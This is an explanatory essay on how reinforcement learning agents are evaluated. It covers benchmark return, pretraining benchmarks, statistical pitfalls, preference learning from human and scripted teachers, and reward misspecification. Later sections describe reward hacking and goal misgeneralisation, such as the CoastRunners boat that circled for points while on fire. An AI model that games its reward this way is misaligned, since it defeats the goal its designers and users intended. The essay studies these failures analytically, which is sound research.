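| Time to threshold | Practice needed to reach a chosen return, here 60 | 200 episodes against 300 |

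(Taylor and Stone also describe the transfer ratio as one total divided by the other, which would be 1.21 here.)

The pretrained agent does better on every measure except final performance, but several of these results depend on how the comparison is set up. If the threshold is 75, the agent trained from scratch reaches it after 400 episodes and the pretrained agent never reaches it. If both agents continued at their final level for another six blocks, their total rewards would be equal, and after that the agent trained from scratch would be ahead. Giving every agent an extra 10 points at the end of each episode, regardless of its behaviour, would lower the transfer ratio to 6,000 / 34,500 = 0.17.

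Pretraining also takes time. If it took 200 episodes, the pretrained agent needed 400 in all to reach a return of 60, more than it would have needed from scratch. Taylor and Stone accept that a researcher may reasonably leave out this time when the aim is to reuse knowledge the agent already has, and most of the methods they surveyed were evaluated without counting it. They recommend reporting several measures because none is sufficient alone. But all five use the same reward function, so reporting more of them can't reveal a problem with the reward itself.

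### Benchmarks for pretrained agents

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, turned this kind of comparison into a standard test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. It has three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm) and four tasks for each, such as standing, running or reaching for a particular spot. The test has two phases:

1. The agent explores for up to 2 million steps without any task reward. It gets only intrinsic reward, for example for reaching situations that it predicts badly.
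2. The agent gets the reward for one task and practises for 100,000 steps. The researcher then measures its return.

Laskin and colleagues divide that return by the return a standard algorithm gets after 2 million steps of training on the task itself. They would consider the benchmark solved if pretrained agents scored close to 100% after much less training on the task. The best of the eight methods they tested reached 40–70%. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pretraining left the score unchanged or made it worse.

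The 100,000-step limit determines which part of the learning curve is measured. In the invented example, the pretrained agent leads by 50 to 20 after 100 episodes of practice, but the other agent leads by 80 to 70 after 500. Laskin and colleagues chose a short limit because they wanted agents that adapt quickly. They considered other tests, such as how varied the agent's exploration was or how well it could pursue a stated goal without further training. But they found variety hard to measure in a general way, and the goal test works only for agents that accept goals as input.

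A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal scores for agents that learn from camera images. It also noted that the surroundings are almost identical in both phases, which makes the test easier for agents that learn to predict their environment. Pretraining still helped when the surroundings changed, but a high score on the original benchmark is better evidence that an agent can adapt quickly to a new reward than to new surroundings.

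Tests of offline-to-online training usually start from a dataset like those in D4RL. The researcher trains an agent on the dataset, measures its normalised score in the simulator, lets it practise there for a fixed number of steps and measures again. The first score shows what the agent learned from the data, and later scores show whether live practice made it better or worse. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) applies offline-to-online training to imitation. Its agents learn from demonstrations, but it still reports the D4RL score, on the grounds that this allows direct comparison across tasks and datasets. That is only partly true, because the meaning of "expert" varies so much between tasks.

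Game scores are also being used again to test language-model agents, though many other benchmarks for these agents report the share of tasks passed. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has agents play unfamiliar games for five episodes, or ten for harder games, and repeats this three times without letting an agent carry experience between trials. It divides each score by a reference score for the game and reports the average, the best episode, the difference between late and early episodes, and the trend per episode. The last two measure learning, which a single average would not show.

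Unlike the Atari and D4RL formulas, this one doesn't subtract a random agent's score, so 0 doesn't mean "no better than random". In the Atari game Atlantis, random play scores 12,850 and an average human scores 29,028.1. With the human score as the reference, the same calculation would give random play a score of 44.

### Why researchers keep using return

The most practical reason is that scoring by return takes much less time than human judging. The Atari emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames per second, 100 times normal speed. If all 500 test episodes in Bellemare and colleagues' experiments ran to their five-minute limit, they would add up to nearly 42 hours of play. A human judge would need a working week to watch that much, while the emulator can run it in about 25 minutes, not counting the time the agent needs to choose its actions.

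Fu and colleagues tested policies in simulators so that anyone could repeat a test with the same reward function and compare results. Recorded data from a real system can't show by itself how a new policy would have performed, because the policy may take actions that the data does not contain. Trials on the real system are hard to standardise, and statistical estimates of the policy's return were not reliable enough. In a 2017 advertising competition that used such estimates, the differences between the top entries and the baseline were not statistically significant, despite an enormous dataset. Successful applications of offline learning had relied on private systems or expensive human labelling, which other laboratories could not easily copy.

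Return also looks like a fair test because it is what the algorithm is supposed to increase. The forum post *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* suggests that the people who most clearly pursue high reward are researchers, who design and select methods for it. The post calls return the "headline metric" and notes that researchers also value methods that need little data or computing power and work across many domains.

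This argument is weaker for a pretrained agent. The agents in URLB train mostly on intrinsic reward, an imitation method copies demonstrations, and a language model starts by predicting text. None of this training was meant to raise the return on the later test. For these agents, return measures how useful the earlier training was for one purpose, but gives little evidence of whether that training did what it was designed to do.

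### Few runs and misleading averages

A published return can be unreliable even as a measure of reward alone. Training involves chance, so the same algorithm can produce a good agent on one run and a poor one on the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that most studies used between 3 and 10 runs. More runs would take a lot of computing time, since even five runs on each of about 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

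To see how much this matters, they ran five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows only two to three hours of play per game. They drew small samples from those runs and calculated the score a study of that size would have published. The median score across games varied so much between samples that a reliable figure needed roughly 50 to 100 runs. For one algorithm, using 5 runs instead of 100 shifted the expected median by more than a third of that algorithm's average lead over a rival.

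The averaging method also affects an agent's overall score. Suppose an agent has a human-normalised score of 50 on nine games and scores 100 points at Boxing, as Bellemare and colleagues' search programs did, which normalises to 829. Its mean over the ten games is 128, which counts as "better than human", although the agent is worse than the human at nine of them. The median is 50, which seems fairer, but an agent could score 0 on nearly half the games without changing its median. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores from all runs and averages the rest. They also recommend reporting a range of plausible values with it.

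An average over tasks depends on which tasks it includes. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) warns that including several slight variants of one task gives that task extra weight. In D4RL's main results, 12 of the 42 tasks use three simulated bodies.

Studies also differ in which scores they count. Some report the best score an agent reached at any point instead of its average at the end. The published score for an algorithm called CURL followed a similar rule and was higher than that of a rival called DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER came out far ahead.

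Their recommendations have caught on, but small samples remain common. *ANO*, for instance, reports an interquartile mean from five runs. An average can also hide failures that a user would care about. Tanaka and Mahmood ran two common algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated robot tasks. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, with returns near 0, and the usual range of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them. A confidence interval is even less help, because it describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks as runs are added, however widely the runs differ. Computed on this task alone, the interquartile mean would drop the best 25 and worst 25 runs, and with them 25 of the 30 failures.

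Tanaka and Mahmood prefer to report the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range. If the 5th-percentile run earns 20 out of 1,000 and the 95th earns 820, the gap is 80%, which shows that the result depends heavily on luck.

A pretrained agent's return depends on chance in both pretraining and adaptation. If a researcher pretrains one agent and adapts it ten times, the ten returns show how much results vary with adaptation, but not how much they would vary if the pretraining were repeated.

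### From more reward to what people would choose

Enough runs can establish that one agent collects more of a benchmark's reward than another. Researchers often conclude that the higher-scoring agent does the task better, which assumes that the reward function describes the task. In three of the Atari games that Bellemare and colleagues tested, Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, the best policy avoided losing points by essentially not playing. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, an agent that neither wins nor loses a point finishes on 0. The reference scores in *Atari-5* convert that into a normalised score of 863, more than eight times the human level.

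Concluding that people would choose the agent with the higher return requires a further assumption. HalfCheetah's reward depends mostly on speed, so if the task is to run fast, the agent with the higher return is probably the better runner. But a person choosing a warehouse robot might prefer a slower one that moves predictably around people. Laskin and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own field, that agents exploring without a task reward may behave in ways nobody intended and could damage themselves or their surroundings. Their benchmark would register such damage only if it lowered the agent's return on the later task. Some experiments on learning from preferences build in this assumption by replacing the human judge with a program that always picks the trajectory with more benchmark reward. Only experiments with people can show whether they would make the same choices.

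## Do people prefer the behaviour that earns more reward?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents that never saw the benchmark reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the clip they preferred. A reward model learned rewards that fitted these choices, and the agent trained on those rewards while the contractors judged clips of its latest behaviour. Earlier researchers had trained agents on human feedback, but on much simpler tasks. RLHF for language models later developed from this method.

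Christiano and colleagues evaluated their agents in two ways. They say that a reward function generates a person's preferences if she always prefers the clip whose rewards add up to more. If that function is known, researchers can measure the agent's return under it, which should be high if the agent has learned her preferences. They call this quantitative evaluation. If nobody knows such a function, they state the goal in words, ask a person how well the behaviour fulfils it, and publish videos. They built the method for the second case, since a designer who already has a good reward function doesn't need people to teach it to the agent. But most of their results, and most of the field's since then, are quantitative.

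### How a reward model learns from choices

People aren't perfectly consistent, so the reward model predicts how likely each choice is. It uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards the model assigns to the steps of clip 1 and clip 2. If clip 1's rewards add up to 5 and clip 2's to 3, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88. Totals of 102 and 100 also give 0.88, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

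At first the model's rewards are arbitrary. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which for each comparison is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if she picks clip 1 and 2.13 if she picks clip 2. An accidental click could produce a much larger loss when one clip is clearly better, since with a reward difference of 10 the loss for the wrong choice is about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time. This changes the probability for clip 1 from 0.88 to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05 = 0.84, and it keeps the loss from any one answer below 3.

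The scale of the rewards matters here, unlike in the theorem about the reward hypothesis. Doubling every reward in the example raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98. A large gap in modelled reward can therefore mean that people feel strongly about the difference between two clips, or just that the difference is easy to see.

Adding a constant to every step, on the other hand, has no effect on these comparisons, because both clips have the same number of steps. In the game of pits and stars, subtracting 1 per step was enough to make the cautious policy rank above the bold one. Choices between clips of equal length can't determine that constant, so they can't settle which of the two policies is better. Christiano and colleagues shifted the modelled rewards to average zero and removed episodes of varying length, which makes the constant harmless. (Their reason for removing them was that an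 episode that ends when the robot falls gives away part of the task.)

The contractors could also say that they couldn't compare two clips. Christiano and colleagues discarded these answers, but the finished reward model still ranks such pairs.

### Where people did better and worse than the benchmark reward

To see how much relying on people reduced performance, Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with a program that always picked the clip with more benchmark reward. They also trained agents directly on the benchmark reward, then scored every agent by that reward.

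On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human choices per task were about as useful as 350 to 700 choices by the program. On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human choices per game usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of the program's choices, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer of the program's choices. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because the contractors made errors, disagreed with each other and worked at an uneven pace. On Q\*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

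People did better than the program in two cases. The contractors judging Ant, a four-legged robot, had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped more than the upright bonus in the benchmark reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent acting at random rarely passes a car, so it rarely gets any reward. The contractors favoured any progress towards passing one, and their agent scored higher than one trained on the game's own reward with a standard algorithm. Each human result comes from a single run, while the program's results are averages of three or five runs, so the smaller differences could be luck.

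These results suggest that people and the benchmark reward mostly agree, but the set-up made agreement likely. The contractors' written instructions were close to a summary of each reward function. They were told, for example, that the simulated cheetah "should move to the right as fast as possible". Christiano and colleagues also removed a penalty on large motor forces from the robots' reward functions, because a person can't see forces in a video. The experiment shows that people can apply a stated rule to short clips well enough to train an agent, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would have preferred without the rule.

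Enduro also shows how far a benchmark reward can be from a particular person's goal. In one qualitative test, the researchers themselves made about 1,300 choices to teach the agent to stay level with the other cars, and it did so for much of each episode. The game's usual goal is to pass as many cars as possible, so a high return would have been a sign of failure.

### Replacing the judges with a program

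Christiano and colleagues used the comparison program, a scripted teacher, only as a reference point, but such programs have since become the usual judge. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who use a language model instead, observe that most work on learning from preferences assumes a scripted teacher with access to the benchmark reward. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite a review of the field from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than themselves. The review appears in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, where Muslimani and Taylor (2024) argue that tests with real human feedback are essential and try their own method with 16 people.

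Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, turned the scripted teacher into a benchmark. They thought a program that always picks the clip with more reward was an unrealistic judge, and added five imperfect ones:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with more benchmark reward |
| Noisy | Picks at random, with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives |
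| Mistaken | Answers like the oracle, but reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to steps near the end of each clip |

The noisy teacher errs more often when two clips earn similar rewards. It picks the worse clip less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5 points of reward, but almost half the time when they differ by 0.1. The mistaken teacher is wrong 10% of the time in both cases.

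The short-sighted teacher multiplies a step's reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip. Suppose one three-step clip earns 3, 0 and 0, and another earns 0, 0 and 2.5. The oracle prefers the first. The short-sighted teacher values the first at 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43 and the second at 2.5, so it prefers the second. In a 50-step clip, the first step would have less than 1% of the weight of the last.

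*B-Pref* uses two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Its agents are pretrained. They first explore without any task reward, because an untrained agent moves so aimlessly that its clips give a judge little to choose between. They then learn from the teacher's answers, and Lee and colleagues score the result as

Normalised return = (average return after learning from preferences) / (average return after training on the benchmark reward)

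A score of 1 means the teacher's answers were as useful to the agent as direct access to the reward. For the robot-arm tasks, the score uses the share of successful attempts instead. Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Both did fairly well with the oracle, skipping and equal teachers and often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On the harder walking task, the skipping and equal teachers led to better results than the oracle.

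### Labels and scores from the same reward function

In these tests, the benchmark reward determines both the answers that train the agent and the agent's final score. Suppose a programmer misplaces a minus sign in the reward for a walking robot, so that moving backwards earns reward. The scripted teacher then prefers clips of backward walking, the reward model learns to reward it, and the agent learns to do it. The agent's normalised return will be close to 1. A person given the instruction "walk forwards" would notice the problem within a few clips, but no person judges the clips in these tests.

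The imperfect teachers don't solve this, because they still judge clips by the benchmark reward, only with errors. The mistaken teacher, for example, reverses a tenth of its answers and follows the reward in the rest. None of the six teachers prefers a clip for something the reward leaves out, such as smooth or predictable movement.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preference Transformer* that the oracle also fits the reward model's assumption about how its judge chooses, because it behaves exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for a judge who never makes an error. People might not fit that assumption. A high score in *B-Pref* is good evidence that an algorithm can recover a known reward function from comparisons, but it is no evidence that people would like the agent.

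### The case for scripted teachers

Recovering a known reward is still worth testing. An algorithm that can't learn what a consistent judge wants is unlikely to do better with an inconsistent one. Scripted teachers also let a researcher change one thing at a time. Lee and colleagues gave each teacher only one fault to see its effect separately, and anyone can repeat their test with exactly the same judge. When people are the judges, the researcher doesn't know the reward function behind their answers, so if the agent does badly, it is hard to tell whether the algorithm failed or the judges were inconsistent.

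Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues attribute the use of synthetic feedback to the cost and complexity of user studies. We can estimate the human time needed for *Residual Reward Models*, a study by Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) of robots that start with a rough reward function and correct it from preferences. The study compared four methods on a button-pressing task, with ten runs each and 5,000 comparisons per run, for a total of 200,000 comparisons. In Christiano and colleagues' study, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At four seconds each, people would need about 220 hours to judge the comparisons for this one task.

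Cost is a better reason to use scripted teachers during development than to never test with people. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human choices cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the same run's computing. A laboratory could probably pay people for its last few experiments even if it can't for all of them.

The best evidence in favour of scripted teachers comes from *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024). Metcalf and colleagues compared a scripted teacher's choices with those of a crowd of people on three simulated tasks (standing, walking and running). The scripted answers were a good substitute under some circumstances, and policies trained on the two sets of answers could perform similarly even when the answers did not agree closely. Human feedback led to better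 performance early in training, and scripted feedback led to better performance at the end. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that scripted teachers are justified for developing algorithms and for testing which parts of an algorithm matter.

It is a little surprising that disagreement did so little harm, because random errors can do a lot. When Cao and colleagues reversed 10% of a scripted teacher's answers on the button-pressing task, an established method succeeded in only 16% of attempts, while an agent trained on the benchmark reward succeeded in all of them. With 15% reversed, the method succeeded in 2.3%. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different tasks and algorithms. But it's plausible that people depart from the benchmark reward in consistent ways, or mostly on pairs where the choice matters little. If so, reversing a scripted teacher's answers at random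 is a poor way to simulate human disagreement.

### What happened when people did the judging

Kim and colleagues trained agents on 12 datasets of recorded behaviour, once with a scripted teacher's choices and once with people's. The researchers made the human choices themselves because they thought that judging robots takes expertise and that crowd workers' answers might be noisy. They watched three-second clips and made between 100 and 1,000 choices per dataset.

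They also compared three kinds of reward model. The first scores each step separately, as in Christiano and colleagues' method. The second and third also use earlier steps. The third, the Preference Transformer, learns how much weight each moment has in a person's judgement, on the theory that people pay most attention to striking moments. In one maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot ant turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. The table gives average scores, first with the scripted teacher's choices and then with people's. The scores are normalised returns for the first two groups of tasks and success rates for the third.

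| Tasks | Trained on benchmark reward | Separate steps | With memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot ant in a maze | 58.8 | 26.3 → 20.2 | 39.0 → 24.3 | 50.0 → 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 79.6 → 62.4 | 85.6 → 71.0 | 80.1 → 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 77.3 → 72.8 | 73.4 → 68.7 | 77.6 → 74.7 |

The two simpler models did worse on all three groups of tasks when people made the choices. On hopping and walking, the model with memory led under the scripted teacher, but the Preference Transformer led under people, so a researcher who had used only the scripted teacher might have picked the wrong method. However, this reversal depends on one of the four datasets in that group, where scores varied widely between runs (39 ± 29 for the Preference Transformer and 86 ± 38 for the model with memory). Without that dataset, the Preference Transformer leads under both the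 scripted teacher and people.

Kim and colleagues found that people and the scripted teacher often disagreed on every group of tasks, and warned that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading. In one pair of clips, the scripted teacher prefers an ant that is closer to the goal but lying on its back, while the human judge prefers one that is farther away but can still walk. The researchers' written instructions had asked judges to count a fall against the ant even if it was closer to the goal, so some of the disagreement reflects a rule missing from the reward function.

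The scores in the table use the benchmark reward, even for agents that learned from people. A lower score could mean that an agent learned badly, or that it learned something the benchmark doesn't reward. Kim and colleagues defend using this reward by saying that their judges were experts who knew the tasks. They also compared finished agents by choosing between pairs of anonymised trajectories, over 40 trials for the maze tasks, and preferred the Preference Transformer's agents. The same few people had taught the agents, so this tested whether the agents suited their own teachers.

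Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare clips of a robot arm opening a window, with 400 comparisons per training run. The volunteers saw two clips side by side, each with its return shown above it, and were asked to avoid ties. Seeing the returns should have pushed them towards the higher-scoring clip when they were unsure. Yet in comparisons like the study's illustrated example, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return. Cao and colleagues explain that behaviour can score well and still look clumsy or indirect to a person. The study shows that such cases exist, but it does not report how often they occurred.

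Kharyal and colleagues asked people to rate clips instead of choosing between them. Ratings can show that two clips are both bad, which a choice between them can't. Of the eight participants, seven rated clips of Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot. They gave 100 ratings per task and chose how many grades to use, which ranged from 4 to 12. Some grades were given to only one clip. Participants reported that the work was easy, with an average workload of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

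Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people care about things the benchmark reward leaves out. That may be true, but at least some of the differences could have simpler explanations. Someone who uses 12 grades will have to put some similar clips in different grades, even if she ranks them in the same order as the benchmark reward does. Someone who is tired or unsure may rate the same behaviour differently an hour later. Comparing ratings with the benchmark reward can't distinguish these explanations, but asking each participant to rate some clips twice would help.

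Agents trained on the participants' ratings still did nearly as well as agents trained on simulated ratings. Success was again measured by return, and the participants didn't judge the finished agents. We know their ratings were good enough to teach an agent to collect benchmark reward, but we don't know whether they liked the agents they helped to train.

### Judging by regret

So far, a preference for the clip with less reward has looked like either a mistake or a sign that the reward leaves something out. A third explanation is that people agree with the reward function but don't judge a clip by adding up its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones it could have made. For a clip,

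Regret = (best total available from the clip's first situation) − (rewards in the clip + best total available from its last situation)

Regret and summed reward can rank two clips of behaviour differently. Suppose an agent in a simple corridor gets −1 for every step and +10 for reaching the finish, where its run ends. In clip A, it starts one step from the finish, steps away, steps back and then finishes. In clip B, it starts ten steps away and takes three steps straight towards the finish.

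| | Rewards in the clip | Sum | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −1, −1, +9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Clip B | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The agent earns 10 more points in clip A, so the Bradley-Terry formula with summed rewards predicts that a person will almost certainly choose that clip. But the agent in clip A started next to the finish and wasted two steps, while the agent in clip B made no mistakes. If we keep the same reward function but use regret in place of summed reward, the formula predicts that a person will choose clip B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88.

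Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did in a simple grid world. Kim and colleagues note that the regret-based method relies on several assumptions. It is also harder to apply to a complicated task, because calculating regret requires knowing the best the agent could have done.

The distinction matters for reward models because nearly all of them assume that people judge clips by summed reward. A model trained on people's choice of clip B would have to assign more reward to three steps in the middle of the corridor than to reaching the finish. Christiano and colleagues recognised that clips are harder to interpret when they start in different situations, and told the Atari contractors to ignore how the agent had reached its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. Contractors who did this would be judging as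 the formula assumes, but it is hard to know how well they followed the instruction.

A related problem is that two versions of a benchmark reward can rank policies the same way and still produce scripted teachers that give opposite answers. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a safe hint of the kind described earlier, worth +6 for every step closer to the finish and −6 for every step away from it. All complete runs from the same starting point gain the same amount, so the ranking of policies that finish and the regret of each clip stay the same. But clip A's sum rises to 13 and clip B's to 15, so a scripted teacher that chose clip A before now chooses clip B.

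Which choice a judge considers best also depends on what the judge thinks the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected people's preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. In the game of pits and stars, two viewers who want the same things can give opposite answers about the same clip. A viewer who thinks the agent never slips will see the route past the pits as an efficient way to collect stars, while one who knows that it falls one time in five may see it as reckless.

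The volunteers who watched the robot arm open a window may have been judging by regret too. The benchmark reward for that task depends on how far open the window is and how close the arm is to the handle. A clip that starts with the window nearly open can earn a lot even if the arm then fumbles, while a clip of an arm moving directly towards a closed window earns little. The volunteers may have preferred the better decisions or just disliked clumsy movement, which the reward doesn't penalise.

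Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing people complete runs that start from the same situation. The best possible total is then the same for every run, so the run with the highest return also has the lowest regret. If people still reliably preferred the run with the lower return, regret could not be the reason, and the reward function would most likely be leaving out something they want. Regret is also less of a problem for scoring finished agents than for learning a reward function from short clips, because researchers usually score agents over complete runs.

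## How do rewards and agents miss the intended goal?

If a reward function leaves out something people want, an agent that learns from it perfectly will still do the wrong thing. Even when the reward function describes the goal correctly, an agent can learn to pursue something else that earned the same reward in training. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralisation, and rewriting the reward function does not fix it.

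*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives a formal test for a misspecified reward. The test compares the reward function a designer wrote with one that fully captures what she wants. It takes the best policy under each function and scores both policies with the second function. If the policy from the written function scores lower, that function is misspecified in that environment. Misspecification often leads to reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the intended goal. Knox and colleagues think the term "reward hacking" is unfair because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function.

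### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed the score would reflect finishing the race and put the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

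The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Its human-normalised score would have been at least 120, so anyone who read only the benchmark results would have thought it was an excellent racer.

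DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a reward shaping error, in which the points for targets were hints that changed which policy was best. A safe hint would have subtracted those points when the boat circled back to its starting point. But these points were already part of the game. Scores borrowed from existing games, like those Bellemare and colleagues used, suit human players, who already know that the goal of a race is to finish.

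### Rewards for driving

Researchers who write their own reward functions make other mistakes. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts them into three types, using road traffic as an example. Suppose the designer wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, which saves fuel. Her reward function is misweighted if it includes both but counts acceleration for too little. It has the wrong ontology if it replaces something she cares about with a different quantity, such as commuting time with average speed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that cars rewarded for average speed might block the on-ramps to a highway. The reward function has the wrong scope if it measures the right thing in too few places, such as on the highway but not on the streets that lead to it. A designer can also leave something out. A reward for progress that ignores the passengers may produce a car that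 accelerates and brakes hard.

Knox and colleagues looked for such faults in published work on self-driving cars. They studied 10 of the 19 publications they reviewed in detail, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. For nine of the 10, they could calculate the return for two simple scenarios, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked.

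Such a function is easy to write by accident. Suppose a car gets 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2, and staying parked earns 0. Any penalty above 5 ranks staying parked above that crash, but it may still be far too small. With a penalty of 10, a car that crashes once every 10 kilometres earns the same as a parked one, and any car that crashes less often earns more. Somebody who would accept at most one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of a million.

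Knox and colleagues worked out this break-even rate for the nine functions. None of them required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from a study of a racing video game, which it would be unfair to hold to the standards of real roads.)

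These faults affect how the functions rank policies, but the top-ranked policy may still be a good one. A car that always arrives safely would presumably earn more under most of these functions than one that crashes, so some of them might pass the formal test for misspecification. But training produces imperfect drivers, and a researcher who compares two of them by return could easily choose the more dangerous one.

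The usual defence of small penalties is that an unskilled agent given a large one learns never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or use a small penalty as a temporary hint and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The defence is even weaker for a pretrained agent that can already drive. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the more practical objection that nobody can check by hand whether a function encourages any undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. That is true of an open-ended search for loopholes, but a designer can compare the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked in a few minutes of arithmetic.

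### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had written a first version, trained an agent on it and kept adjusting the function until the agent behaved well enough. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way.

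Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards. Each had an hour to train an agent for a small grid game that lasts 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The rewards submitted by 53% of participants failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, the best policy under their reward did worse than the best policy under the game's score.

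One participant gave a reward of −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two and 1 for being neither. This looks reasonable and works when the food is three steps from the water, but it fails when the food is nine steps away. An agent that stays at the water and drinks collects 0.5 per step, or about 100 over the game, but its score is 0 because it never eats. By a rough calculation, going back and forth to the food earns about 0.6 per step in the near layout but only 0.4 in the far one, where the agent has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it reaches the food. A designer who tested only the near layout would miss this failure.

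Most participants (83%) set rewards by asking how good it is to be in each situation. Only 30% mentioned the total reward over time, which is what the agent maximises. Nearly all (97%) added hints, although every available algorithm could learn from the score alone.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted, tuning their reward function to one algorithm at the expense of others. But the threshold for overfitting was low. They counted a participant if any earlier attempt beat the final one by 20,000 points with any of three algorithms, which over 5,000 training episodes averages only 4 steps per 200-step episode. The participants were also mostly students working on a single game.

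Their computer experiments are better evidence of overfitting. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same game and ranked the functions by how well the agents scored. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings). A benchmark reward tuned with one algorithm may therefore favour that algorithm in later comparisons.

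### A means rewarded as an end

The participant whose agent stayed at the water had rewarded a means to eating as if it were valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a little of this confusion can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Its simplest example has three situations, which a story about a repair robot can illustrate.

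The robot earns 0 while it waits for a machine to break down, which has a 1% chance of happening on each step. It then opens the machine and earns −1 for every step the machine is open. Finishing the repair earns 20, and the robot goes back to waiting. It can also leave the machine open for any number of steps. Suppose the designer, who knows that every repair starts with an open machine, gives +1 for an open machine instead of −1.

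A full repair takes 102 steps on average: 100 of waiting, one with the machine open and one to finish. Since the robot works indefinitely, Marklund and colleagues compare policies by their average reward per step.

| Policy | Reward the designer wants | Reward the designer wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Finish every repair | (20 − 1) / 102 = 0.19 | (20 + 1) / 102 = 0.21 |
| Leave the machine open | −1 | 1 |

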